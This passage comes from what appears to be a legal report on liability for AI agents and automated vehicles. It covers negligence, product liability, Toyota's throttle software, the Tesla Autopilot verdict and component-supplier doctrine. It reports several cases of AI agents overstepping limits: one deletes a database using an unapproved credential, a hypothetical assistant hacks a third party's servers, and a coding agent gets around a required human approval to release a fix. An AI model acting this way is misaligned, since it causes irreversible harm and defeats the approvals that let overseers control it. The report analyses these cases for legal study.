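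The recovery also changes the claim, because the remaining loss is mostly a weekend of disruption and manual work. Much of that happened because nobody at PocketOS knew the data still existed. Railway kept disaster backups at another site, but Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. If Crane's figure of thirty hours is right, the most useful precaution against this part of the loss was a support team that could find the backups on Friday evening, which has little to do with AI.

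### How to describe an unexpected harm

IMDA's group disagreed about how foreseeability applies to agents. A company owes a duty of care only if it could foresee some risk of harm to the claimant. If it does owe one, only the type of harm has to be foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the British case behind this rule, workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a lamp fell in and exploded, burning a boy. The boy won because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them, even though the explosion was a surprise.

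On this approach, a company can seldom escape liability by showing that its agent did something bizarre. PocketOS is an easy case because data loss is the most obvious risk when programs can delete databases. Alice's case depends on how a judge describes the harm. Financial loss is an obvious risk with a booking assistant that handles card details, but loss from a break-in at someone else's data centre sounds much less predictable. The group also thought it arguable that hacking was an abnormal and disproportionate step for a personal assistant. The law has no fixed rule on how broad the description of the harm should be, so each side will choose the description that helps its case.

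Some members argued that the unpredictability of agents is itself foreseeable, because everyone in the industry knows that agents behave in unexpected ways, and that a company that gives an agent a web browser accepts the risk. If this were enough, foreseeability would exclude nothing, and companies would be liable for whatever their agents did, which would amount to strict liability. The group recognized this and thought that foreseeability would remain a problem unless someone could define the type of harm.

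Published incidents can show that similar harms were foreseeable. After the Australian gym case, a company that sells booking assistants can hardly say that no one could expect one to tamper with a booking system. Jurors may accept this argument more readily than judges. Jorge Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat an AI's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

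### When everyone has taken care

The group also considered that the break-in could have happened even if every party in Alice's case had taken reasonable care. A negligence claim would then fail against all of them. Z and the people whose data leaked, who had no say in how the agent worked, would bear the loss.

This may happen less often than it seems. One member described a real coding agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the release. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval and released the fix. Alice's agent did much the same while she was asleep. Each such incident raises the standard for later companies, because once they know that agents sometimes bypass an approver who doesn't answer, a reasonable system provider has to test for it. A provider that doesn't will struggle to argue that it took care.

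In some cases no company will have been negligent, and members disagreed about who should pay. Some compared these cases to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a reservoir's owner had to pay for flooding a neighbour's mine although he had not been careless. Others didn't want to class agents with dangerous things, and worried that liability without fault would treat companies that invest in testing the same as companies that don't. The first group replied that even careful companies release agents knowing that they are unpredictable.

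American courts will probably keep applying negligence rules for now. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard the technology as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that a company was careless in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its system, and the industry currently has few settled practices to compare the company's conduct with.

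### Whether negligence can do the job

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that existing tort law needs only targeted adjustments, though many scholars think AI's unpredictability breaks the rules on causation. Herbosch points out that courts already handle similar uncertainty in medical cases, where nobody can be sure that proper treatment would have cured the patient.

Suppose a model destroys data in 10 of every 10,000 comparable tasks, and better training would have cut this to 1. If the training would have introduced no new failures, it would have prevented 9 of the 10, so there is a 90 per cent chance that it would have prevented any given one. This is well above the 50 per cent that courts usually require. If the training would have cut the rate to only 6 in 10,000, the chance is 40 per cent, and the victim gets nothing under the ordinary rule. Some courts let patients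 recover damages for a lost chance of a cure, and a court that extended this to AI could award 40 per cent of the loss.

Differences in the available evidence weaken the comparison. Doctors publish survival rates and have professional standards for most treatments. A victim of an AI agent would need the developer's test results, and the tests might not resemble the task that went wrong. Some of IMDA's members added that there is no accepted measure of how much training data is enough, so it is hard to say what a careful developer would have done. Others agreed with Herbosch that courts could adapt gradually, as they have with other technologies.

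*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by Ramakrishnan, also defends negligence but would change it more. It argues that general-purpose models do so many things that a broad, flexible duty to take care suits them better than rules designed for particular products. It adds that negligence takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to other people.

In many US states, a victim who has suffered only financial loss, with no injury or property damage, can rarely recover in negligence, so PocketOS's claim could fail even if it proved carelessness. Ramakrishnan proposes extending the duty of care to economic and emotional harm when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. Breaking into Z's servers clearly qualifies. The PocketOS agent is a doubtful case because, although it used a credential for a purpose nobody had approved, a human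 engineer who did that while trying to fix a fault would more likely be fired than prosecuted.

The other change would let a victim reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model acted much as a criminal would or clearly fell short of what people can legitimately expect of it. Product liability already has a rule like this. Z would not have to find out what was wrong with the model's training, because the break-in would be enough evidence to reach a jury. The law professor Anat Lior made a similar point to Axios, saying that if an automated vehicle runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault without examining the underlying data.

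This kind of inference is less helpful when several companies are involved. At PocketOS, it would direct attention to Anthropic, whose model chose to delete the volume, although Railway could have prevented the loss far more easily. Anthropic could still present evidence that it took care and point to Railway, so the rule would mainly shift the work of explaining the failure from the victim to a company with better access to the facts. That seems fair, provided the developer can get the scaffold's and the tool provider's records.

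Ramakrishnan's more serious concern is that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating new dangers, because any findings they publish give future claimants evidence. Ramakrishnan thinks no change to negligence law would cure this, and it undercuts the part of the working group's scheme that counts disclosure as a precaution. Calo is more hopeful, and told Axios that negligence can push AI companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Negligence probably works best for precautions that outsiders can see, such as a delay on deletions, and worst for risks that only the developer has studied. For those risks, Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work before anyone is harmed.

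### How contracts move the loss

When companies have a contract with each other, its terms may matter more than which of them was careless. IMDA's group thought contracts were an efficient way to assign known risks in advance. For instance, a company whose agents buy supplies might negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week, so that an employee can review the orders every few days.

But the stronger party usually writes the terms. A model developer can warn that its model may behave unexpectedly and decline responsibility for the results. The system provider can pass the same warning to the deployer, which passes it to the user. The group feared that every risk would end up with the user, who has the least power to reduce it. Members doubted that a general warning helps anyone. It is accurate, but Alice can't tell from it what to guard against, and a general-purpose agent can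 do too many things for anyone to list every risk. They thought developers should describe an agent's limits in language users can understand, and shouldn't advertise reliability while disclaiming it in the small print.

A contract ordinarily doesn't bind outsiders. Z never accepted Y's terms, so Y can't simply rely on them to defeat Z's claim, although a court might consider them when deciding whether Y owed Z a duty. If Z won, Y could use the clause that makes users responsible for the agent's actions to seek the money from Alice, even though she had been careful. Under Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act, Y could enforce that clause against a consumer only if it was reasonable, but business customers generally get less protection.

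PocketOS is a supplier as well as a business customer. The car-rental firms had contracts with PocketOS and presumably none with Cursor, Anthropic or Railway, so their natural claim is against PocketOS for failing to provide the service they paid for. If its own suppliers' terms limited compensation to a few months' fees, PocketOS would have to bear any remaining loss itself.

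## Proving a defect without finding the faulty part

Under strict product liability, a cyclist hit by a self-driving delivery van doesn't have to show what any company did wrong. She can argue that the finished van was too dangerous to sell and leave the manufacturer to work out whether the perception module or the planner failed.

The plaintiff still has to prove a defect, and jurors can't see one in software the way they could see a cracked sensor mount. American courts let jurors judge the design of the whole product instead or, in some circumstances, infer a defect from the way the product failed.

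### Judging the design as a whole

Florida courts use two tests for a design defect, which Tesla (2025) set out in a motion after losing the trial described below. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, whether they use it for its intended purpose or in some other way the maker could foresee. A van that steers into a cyclist in broad daylight fails this test, and jurors need little or no expert help to see that. The test is harder to apply at dusk, because most people have no settled idea of how well a van's software should recognise a cyclist in poor light, and any idea they do have may come from the maker's advertising.

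Under the risk-utility test, jurors ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and whether the product was not reasonably safe without it. Suppose a manufacturer sells 10,000 vans without thermal cameras, which would have cost $150 per van, or $1.5 million in total. Over the vans' lifetime, the cameras would have prevented five collisions that cost $500,000 each, or $2.5 million in total. The design is probably defective, unless the cameras would have created new dangers, such as sudden braking for warm exhaust fumes. This calculation is much like Learned Hand's negligence formula. The cyclist has to show that a thermal camera would probably have detected her, but she doesn't have to explain why the existing cameras missed her.

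The details vary by state. Georgia's list of factors includes how easily the user could have avoided the danger and whether the maker could have spread the loss through its prices or insurance. Florida requires jurors to consider the technical knowledge that existed when the maker built the product, so they don't judge an old product by newer technology.

### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

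Sometimes a claimant can't propose a better design because nobody knows what went wrong. Under the malfunction doctrine, jurors may infer a defect from the failure. In the American Law Institute's version, the accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and the claimant must rule out other likely causes. If a new, unmodified van with nobody at the controls accelerates into a wall, jurors may conclude that it was defective. The claimant doesn't have to show which part failed, or whether the flaw was in the design or in how that van was made.

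Ruling out other causes is usually the hard part. *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices* (Selna, 2013) discusses Georgia cases in which claimants failed to do this. In one, a truck's brakes failed, and the cause could have been a defect, a bad repair, or the heavy trailer the truck was towing. In another, the airbags did not open in a car that had been driven 50,000 miles in three years, and no expert had ruled out other causes.

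Claims about software agents would often face the same problem as the truck claim. The customer writes part of the prompt, sets the permissions and connects outside tools, and any of these might explain a failure. PocketOS could hardly argue that the loss of its database proves a defect in Cursor's agent, because the deletion also depended on a token that PocketOS had left on the machine. The doctrine is better suited to a vehicle that its owner can't reconfigure, although a human driver adds another possible cause.

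### What NASA found in Toyota's electronics

Courts applied these rules to complicated vehicle software well before they faced AI agents. In the early 2000s Toyota introduced an electronic throttle, in which a computer reads the accelerator pedal and decides how much air to let into the engine. Some drivers reported that their cars had sped up by themselves. In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles in the United States for two mechanical faults, pedals that stuck and pedals that floor mats could trap. Members of Congress wanted to know whether the electronics could also cause the acceleration, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, brought in engineers from NASA.

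During the ten-month study, the engineers examined the circuits and more than 280,000 lines of code, and bombarded vehicles with electromagnetic radiation to see whether it would disturb them. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) lists the methods used on the software, including automated scans of the source code and model checking, which searches for sequences of events that could lead to a fault. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2019), NASA found no electronic flaw that could open the throttle far enough to cause dangerous high-speed acceleration. Ray LaHood, then Transportation Secretary, made the stronger claim that there was "no electronic-based cause".

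The findings themselves were more cautious. According to a passage quoted in Emison (2011), it is unrealistic to prove that such a complex system could not cause unintended acceleration, and the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system".

### Bookout v. Toyota

In 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in Oklahoma when her 2005 Camry failed to stop. The crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, had access to Toyota's source code for about 18 months in a secure room in Maryland and reviewed it with three other engineers from his firm.

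*2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr's slides for the trial, describes an engine computer that ran 24 small programs called tasks. One, known in the litigation as Task X, calculated how far the throttle should open, and another moved the throttle to that position. If a memory error stopped Task X, the throttle could stick at the last calculated position, or move to a new one if the error also corrupted the command. The accelerator pedal would then have no effect.

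Toyota had built in several safeguards, but Barr argued that this one failure could defeat them all:

- All five of the fail-safe modes that NASA had described, such as switching off the engine, ran inside Task X and would die with it.
- The watchdog, which restarts a computer when its software stops responding, could not detect the death of most tasks.
- A separate monitor chip compared brake signals, but it reacted only when the driver pressed or released the brake. A driver who was already braking when Task X died would have to lift their foot completely, which few people would do in a runaway car.

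In one test with cruise control set to 68 miles an hour, the software task's failure made the car accelerate past 90, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

Such tests show what happens if Task X dies, but they can't show that it died in Bookout's car. Barr found several kinds of programming error that could corrupt memory, but acknowledged that he could not say with complete certainty which was responsible. More testing would not have settled the matter, because each of the 24 tasks can be running or dead. That makes 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, combinations to try, even before varying the car's speed or the driver's reactions. The computer also kept no record of software failures, and restarting the car cleared the problem.

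Barr therefore argued largely by elimination. Inspections had found no mechanical fault, photographs showed no sign that a floor mat had trapped the pedal, and the car should have stopped sooner if the throttle had been closed. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers, quoted in Safety Research & Strategies (2013), thought Toyota "just couldn't explain" the skid marks, which showed that Bookout had been braking. Barr concluded that the undetected death of Task X was more likely than not the cause.

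Barr's account is weakest in explaining the braking. He relied on a report that the car sped up when the driver pumped the brakes, but pumping normally means releasing the pedal, which should have triggered the monitor chip. He answered that many people who pump the brakes never release them fully. That is plausible, but there was no record of Bookout's foot movements to confirm it.

In October 2013 the jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation. Toyota settled before the jurors could decide on punitive damages.

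Barr's findings conflict less with NASA's than the verdict might suggest, because he had information that NASA lacked. By his account, Toyota told NASA that one critical area of memory was at most 41 per cent full, but he calculated that it was 94 per cent full. NASA also wrongly believed that the main chip could correct memory errors. Neither investigation traced a crash to a specific software error.

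The monitor chip's software came from a supplier, Denso. A Toyota witness testified that the company did not receive the source code for such chips or review their design. NASA had not seen the code either. District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013) names three Toyota companies and a parts maker, Aisan Industry, as defendants, but not Denso. The plaintiffs could sue Toyota over the finished car, including the monitor chip, a safeguard whose code Toyota had never read.

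### The federal ruling in the St. John case

The same month, James Selna, a federal judge in California, had to decide whether a similar claim could go to trial. In April 2009, Ida St. John, who was 83, had stopped her 2005 Camry at a stop sign outside a school in Columbus, Georgia. She testified that when she took her foot off the brake to turn right, the car "just went wild". It crossed the school grounds and hit a tree, then a brick column at the entrance to the gymnasium. Toyota said she had pressed the accelerator by mistake. Insurance Journal (2013) reported that by the time of Selna's decision, the company had settled other owners' claims for economic loss for about $1.6 billion.

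Toyota asked Selna to reject the claim without a trial because no expert could identify the error that had opened the throttle. He refused because Georgia law did not require a claimant to specify the exact defect. Georgia judges had already accepted circumstantial evidence of manufacturing defects, for example in a case about a burst tyre. The burst had destroyed the material that might have explained it, and the judges could not accept that a maker would escape liability whenever a defect destroyed its own evidence.

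No Georgia decision had clearly extended this reasoning to design defects. Selna predicted that the state's supreme court would extend it to this case, because the Camry's software kept no record of its own failures. He wrote that the lack of any identified failure would have supported Toyota if the software had kept such a record, but was inconclusive without one. A manufacturer can therefore benefit from a log that shows no failures only if its product is built to record them.

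Selna was much stricter about what the experts could tell jurors. Barr could explain how tasks die and why the fail-safes might not have engaged, but he could not testify that a software error had caused this crash. The experts had identified many possible causes, and Selna thought the connection between any of them and the collision was "too tenuous". He also excluded evidence about a particular bug that might have opened the throttle fully, because the plaintiff's experts could have tested the theory but had not. An Oklahoma jury therefore heard an opinion from Barr about a 2005 Camry that a federal judge would have excluded in a case about the same model.

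If the jurors believed that St. John had not touched the accelerator, they could conclude that the car had malfunctioned, because Toyota had offered no other explanation. Selna distinguished the cases on brakes and airbags because everyone in those cases agreed that something had malfunctioned and disputed the cause, whereas here the parties disagreed about whether the car had malfunctioned at all.

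The ruling helps people who could never find a fault in someone else's code. It also means that a dispute about software can depend on a driver's memory of which pedal she pressed. The Department of Transportation calls pedal errors an industry-wide problem, and a driver who makes one may sincerely believe that she was braking. Selna answered that jurors decide whether to believe a witness, which is true, but they would have had little to check the driver's account against.

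### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs did not have to show that anything had malfunctioned. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that can steer and control speed but requires the driver to pay attention. While he was reaching for a phone he had dropped, the car passed a stop sign at just over 60 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with the plaintiffs separately. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame, but the court sent the most important defect claims to trial, as Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports.

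One of the plaintiffs' main arguments was that Tesla should have used geofencing, which disables a feature outside approved areas, to keep Autopilot off roads it was not designed for. The other was that Autopilot monitored drivers too weakly, because it checked for hands on the wheel but did not use a camera to see whether they were watching the road. Autopilot had previously locked McGee out for taking his hands off the wheel. Mary Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser who testified for the plaintiffs, said that before the crash Tesla had been having trouble with drivers who ignored its warnings. She said she believed Tesla had not adopted geofencing because it wanted "to sell more cars" (Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025)).

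A third theory was that the car should have braked for the parked SUV. Tesla disclosed in its motion that the Model S had detected the SUV and correctly classified it as outside its lane. The detection came from a "shadow mode", which collected data for developing future features and could not brake or steer. An investigator checking each module might therefore have found that they all worked as designed. The plaintiffs objected to the design, including the decision to leave so much to a driver who might stop watching.

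In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, lists awards of $59 million to Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million to Angulo, or $129 million in total. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla owed roughly $243 million altogether. The jurors had also heard arguments over how Tesla handled the crash data.

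It mattered that the victims were bystanders, because in most states a driver who bore 67 per cent of the fault would recover nothing, however defective the design. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver.

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict, and she refused in February 2026. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and reports that she found no new arguments in Tesla's request.

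### The appeal

Tesla has taken the case to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In its motion to Bloom, it argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. More than 70 models offered driver assistance, and only the Cadillac CT6 restricted it by geofencing. Tesla considers even that comparison unfair, because Cadillac's system let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Only four cars monitored drivers with cameras. Emergency braking systems reacted only to vehicles ahead in the same lane. In its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supporting Tesla, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a car that brakes for objects beside the road may also brake for things that aren't there and cause a collision behind it.

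Tesla also maintains that McGee alone caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds. He had driven the road dozens of times and admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have designed for carelessness like McGee's. The jurors accepted this argument, and Bloom thought it well supported. A company that sells a system called Autopilot can expect some drivers to trust it too much. Five years after the crash, NHTSA described a mismatch between Autopilot's "weak driver engagement system" and the wide freedom drivers had to use it. Tesla objects that the jury should have judged the car by what was known in 2019.

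Tesla's comparison with other cars is persuasive on emergency braking, since the plaintiffs never identified a car that would have stopped. It is less persuasive on geofencing, because Florida's statute refers to the state of "scientific and technical knowledge", not what most manufacturers chose to sell, and Cadillac's car suggests that the knowledge existed. The plaintiffs' problem with geofencing is causation. If Autopilot had refused to run on that road, McGee might have kept his eyes up when the phone fell, but drivers reach for dropped phones in ordinary cars too. The evidence of causation seems thin, but Tesla would still find it hard to win on this point because an appeals court has to accept any reasonable inference that the jurors drew.

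The punitive damages look more vulnerable. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Tesla only on this issue, relies on a 2025 Florida appeals court decision that rejected punitive damages over Autopilot on facts the foundation considers similar. It argues that a manufacturer that met industry standards and tried to reduce the risks has not behaved badly enough to deserve punishment, especially when someone else was mainly at fault.

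The size of the award is also in dispute. Tesla argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation after it is reduced for McGee's fault, which would limit them to about $128 million. If the cap were based on the full $129 million instead, it would be $387 million, and the award would be well within it. The foundation also argues that the Constitution allows no more than a one-to-one ratio here, or about $43 million. A ruling for Tesla on any of these points would leave the finding of a defect in place.

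More broadly, the Chamber worries that manufacturers will drop new safety features if adding one exposes them to liability for not adding more. This could happen, but a manufacturer could also keep the feature and restrict where drivers can use it, as Cadillac did.

### Treating the computer as a driver

*Benavides* took nearly seven years from the crash to the ruling that upheld the verdict, and Barr's team spent 18 months examining Toyota's code. That much time makes sense when a claim is worth millions, but a cyclist with a broken wrist could not find a lawyer willing to spend it.

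William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who also testified against Toyota in *Bookout*, have proposed a simpler approach for automated vehicles. While an automated driving system is in control, courts would treat it as a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. If it drove in a way that would be negligent for a human, the manufacturer would have to pay for the harm.

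In the delivery van case, the cyclist would need evidence of how the van moved and what a careful driver could have seen, much as she would after a collision with an ordinary van. Video and witnesses might be enough. She would not need the source code or an alternative design, and who supplied the perception module would not matter to her. The comparison with a human only provides a standard for judging the van's driving.

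Courts have no such standard when they try to apply employers' liability to software, but for driving they can borrow one from traffic law and a century of decisions about human motorists. The standard also applies to each occasion separately. A human who runs a red light can't escape liability by proving that they are safer than average, and under this proposal a manufacturer couldn't escape it by pointing to its vehicles' excellent overall record.

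A human standard may sometimes be too low. If the van carries radar that works in the dark, its maker should not be excused because a human would have missed the cyclist too. The cyclist could still bring a product-liability claim, but that is expensive. The proposal is hardest to apply when a human and a computer share the driving, as in McGee's car, because someone first has to decide which of them was responsible at the time.

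Courts could extend the idea to software agents, for instance by comparing an agent that pays invoices with a careful bookkeeper. A bookkeeper who paid a supplier because of a line of text hidden in a document would probably have been careless. But many agents do work that no human does in the same way, such as coordinating thousands of subagents, so courts would have no obvious person to compare them with.

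### Whether suppliers would still take care

If the manufacturer always pays, the companies that make the parts may have less reason to improve them. The same objection applies to ordinary product liability whenever the victim sues only the maker of the finished product.

Suppose the supplier of the van's perception module could retrain it for $1 million and prevent $5 million in collision losses. If the manufacturer bears all the losses, the supplier gains nothing by retraining. But the manufacturer would benefit from paying the supplier up to $5 million to do it. It could also require the supplier to cover losses from missed detections, or buy from a competitor. So the supplier can have a strong incentive to take care even if no victim sues it, provided the manufacturer knows the module is weak and has enough bargaining power to act.

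Toyota already faced strict liability for its cars, but it had not reviewed the code in the monitor chip that Denso supplied. Barr told the Oklahoma jury that a short instruction on that chip could have reset the engine computer whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. He put the extra cost per car at zero, because the chip already had the necessary memory and inputs. If he was right, liability had not been enough to make Toyota look for a free precaution in a supplier's part.

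Direct liability might have given Denso a reason to suggest the change itself. But Denso could have replied that it built what Toyota ordered, and the law often protects the maker of a sound component from claims about the product it went into. The objection is therefore a good reason to let manufacturers recover money from careless suppliers, but a poor reason to make an injured cyclist identify the supplier before anyone pays her. The manufacturer can inspect the van, has contracts with the suppliers and can insist on access to their code before it buys. It will need that access to recover its money, because it usually has to show that the supplier's part was the one that failed.

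## When the supplier of one component is liable

A manufacturer that has compensated an injured person can't recover the money from a supplier just by showing that the supplier's part was involved. In a Texas case, the garbage truck manufacturer Crane Carrier sought reimbursement from Bostrom Seating, which had made the seat of a driver hurt in a rollover. According to *The Buck Stops Here*, a Florida Bar Journal article on suppliers' liability, Crane lost in 2004 because the driver's own expert had testified that the seat was not defective, and because Crane had designed the truck and chosen the seat.

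The Texas Supreme Court applied the component parts doctrine, which the American Law Institute set out in section 5 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. Under section 5, a company that sells or otherwise distributes a component is liable for harm from the finished product in either of two situations:

- **Defective part:** the component was itself defective, and that defect caused the harm.
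- **Integration:** the supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

The harm must be to people or property, so the doctrine offers little to a business that has only lost money.

### A sound press in a dangerous production line

The Supreme Court of Tennessee adopted section 5 in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), a case that shows how a sound part can end up in a dangerous product. McArthur Davis worked on a line of metal presses at a microwave-oven factory in Memphis. Komatsu made the presses, and each had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stopped the line when interrupted. Another company, Orii, designed the line's layout to the factory owner's specifications. The layout placed an unloading robot inside the last press's beam,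 so the line could run only with that light curtain switched off. Davis reached in to remove scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand.

Davis's expert criticised the line as a whole rather than the press itself. Orii settled, and a federal trial judge rejected the claims against Komatsu. A system provider would create a similar danger if it switched off a model's requests for confirmation so that an agent could run overnight.

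The Tennessee judges quoted the Institute's official comments, which explain that without this legal protection, suppliers like Komatsu would have to study products they had no role in developing and second-guess the companies that designed them. A model developer with thousands of customers would find that even harder than a maker of presses would.

According to the comments, a supplier can participate substantially by designing a component specifically for one product, helping to modify the product so that the component fits, or playing a large part in choosing the component. Neither building a part to the buyer's specification nor giving technical advice is enough by itself.

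*The Buck Stops Here* favours the doctrine but notes an exception. A supplier that knows far more than the manufacturer about the risks of a particular use may be liable even if its part is sound. This exception could matter a great deal for AI, because model developers have often run tests their customers have never seen.

### Four ways to supply a model

Suppose a company sells an agent that reads scanned prescriptions and programs pill dispensers in patients' homes. The agent reads 0.5 milligrams as 5, and a patient becomes seriously ill. Whether the model's developer is liable depends partly on how it supplied the model.

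When a developer sells the same model to everyone through an online interface, the system provider builds the agent. Coffee beans contaminated with arsenic are a simple example of a defective raw material, because they would be dangerous in anybody's coffee (Fischer 2002). Defects in a base model are rarely so clear-cut. If the model misreads decimal points in doses much more often than comparable models, and better training would have fixed the problem, the patient can argue that the model itself was defective. If every available model occasionally makes the mistake, the stronger complaint is that the agent never compared the dose with the drug's normal maximum, a check that belongs in the scaffold.

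The patient would struggle to prove that the supplier substantially participated in integrating the component, because providing general documentation and technical support doesn't count. In a case that reached the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, the trial judge treated Fuji as the supplier of a generator's engine, not the maker of the generator, and held that it had no duty to warn the people who died.

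Unlike an engine, an online model keeps running on its developer's servers. A developer that can see thousands of prescriptions arriving from one customer would need little research to learn how that customer uses the model, so a court might expect the developer to warn the customer about a known weakness with decimal points.

*Tuned for one customer.* If the developer trains a version of the model for the dispenser and helps decide how the agent will use it, its role roughly matches what the comments describe as substantial participation. If the customer supplies the training examples and specifies the result, the developer can argue that it only built to specification. Many projects will fall between the two, and the engineers' emails to each other may matter more than the contract's description of the work.

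A developer that releases a model as downloadable weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, may never learn that the dispenser company exists. Integration is then almost impossible to prove. The developer could still be liable for a defect in the model itself, though it would probably dispute whether giving a file away makes it a commercial distributor. Section 5 covers companies in the business of "otherwise distributing" components, so charging nothing may not be a complete defence.

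A company that supplies both the model and the scaffold, as OpenAI does with Codex, has assembled the finished agent and can't use the doctrine to avoid responsibility for how the pieces fit together. But if another business builds that agent into a larger product, such as the pill dispenser, the whole agent becomes a component, and its maker can invoke the doctrine.

Beatriz Botero Arcila, in *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), draws on the law of component suppliers to propose five factors for cases like these:

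- the relative expertise of the companies involved
- the point in the AI's life cycle at which safety measures would be most efficient
- the context in which someone deployed the system
- whether the supplier should have foreseen the particular use and its risks
- how far each company participated in the harmful outcome

The factors can support holding different companies liable. The model developer knows most about why its model misreads decimals, but the system provider knows that the number is a dose and can easily check it. In this example, the case against the system provider seems stronger. It would be weaker if the model had generated a made-up but plausible dose that passed every check the system provider could reasonably have added.

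### The claim against Google over Character.AI

An American judge has considered how section 5 applies to a language model, though only at an early stage of a case. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google, the app's maker Character Technologies, and that company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas.

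In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true when deciding whether the claims could proceed. According to the complaint, Shazeer and De Freitas developed a language model called LaMDA at Google. Google refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and launched Character.AI almost a year later. Google began providing Character.AI with specialised cloud computing in May 2023. In August 2024, Google licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

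Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that the complaint did not identify any proprietary Google part in it. Conway agreed that Google had not supplied a component if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. She cited a case in which generic drug makers had copied brand-name companies' labels, and the brand-name companies did not count as suppliers of the generic drugs. But she let the claim proceed because Garcia also alleged that the model underneath Character.AI was invented and first built at Google, and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app.

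This distinction would probably not protect the developer of an open-weight model. Character Technologies would have learned from Google's public research how to build something similar, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights installs the developer's actual component.

Conway found that the cloud arrangement, as alleged, was enough to count as substantial participation by Google. According to the complaint, Character.AI "wouldn't be a product" without Google's chips. She contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company had designed seats jointly with the carmaker Saturn, and the judge did not consider that substantial participation.

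Her reasoning on this point is not very convincing. A car wouldn't be a product without steel either, but steelmakers don't take part in designing cars just by supplying it. According to the ruling, Character.AI was already public on the web, and Sewell had started using it, before the cloud partnership began. The allegation about where the model was built seems a better basis for saying that Google took part in the design. If jointly designing a seat isn't enough for liability, a developer that tunes a model together with one customer has a respectable argument that its work isn't enough either. These two decisions look contradictory on the surface, as Fischer observed decisions about component suppliers often do.

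Conway also treated the app as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from its design, including the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not so far as they arose from the ideas in the conversations. This distinction is hard to apply to a base model, because the same training produces both the mannerisms and the ideas in its output.

A separate claim that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies also survived. The claim required actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and Conway thought Google's knowledge could be inferred from its alleged internal reports on LaMDA's dangers. That lends some support to Ramakrishnan's worry that lawsuits discourage developers from studying their own models.

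No court tested these allegations. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported an agreement in principle in January 2026. According to ABC 17 News, the agreement covered Google, Character.AI and both founders, and the defendants also settled four other cases. They did not immediately disclose the terms. After the earlier ruling, Google had told Law360 that it did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it".

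The ruling came from one trial judge, who allowed a claim to continue on unusual facts. The supplier had once employed its customer's founders, allegedly built the customer's first model, and later rehired the founders. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), a commentary by the lawyer Lena Kempe, therefore overstates the ruling when it calls it "a complete game-changer" that could bring the whole AI supply chain into court.

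### The suppliers of the Boeing 737 MAX

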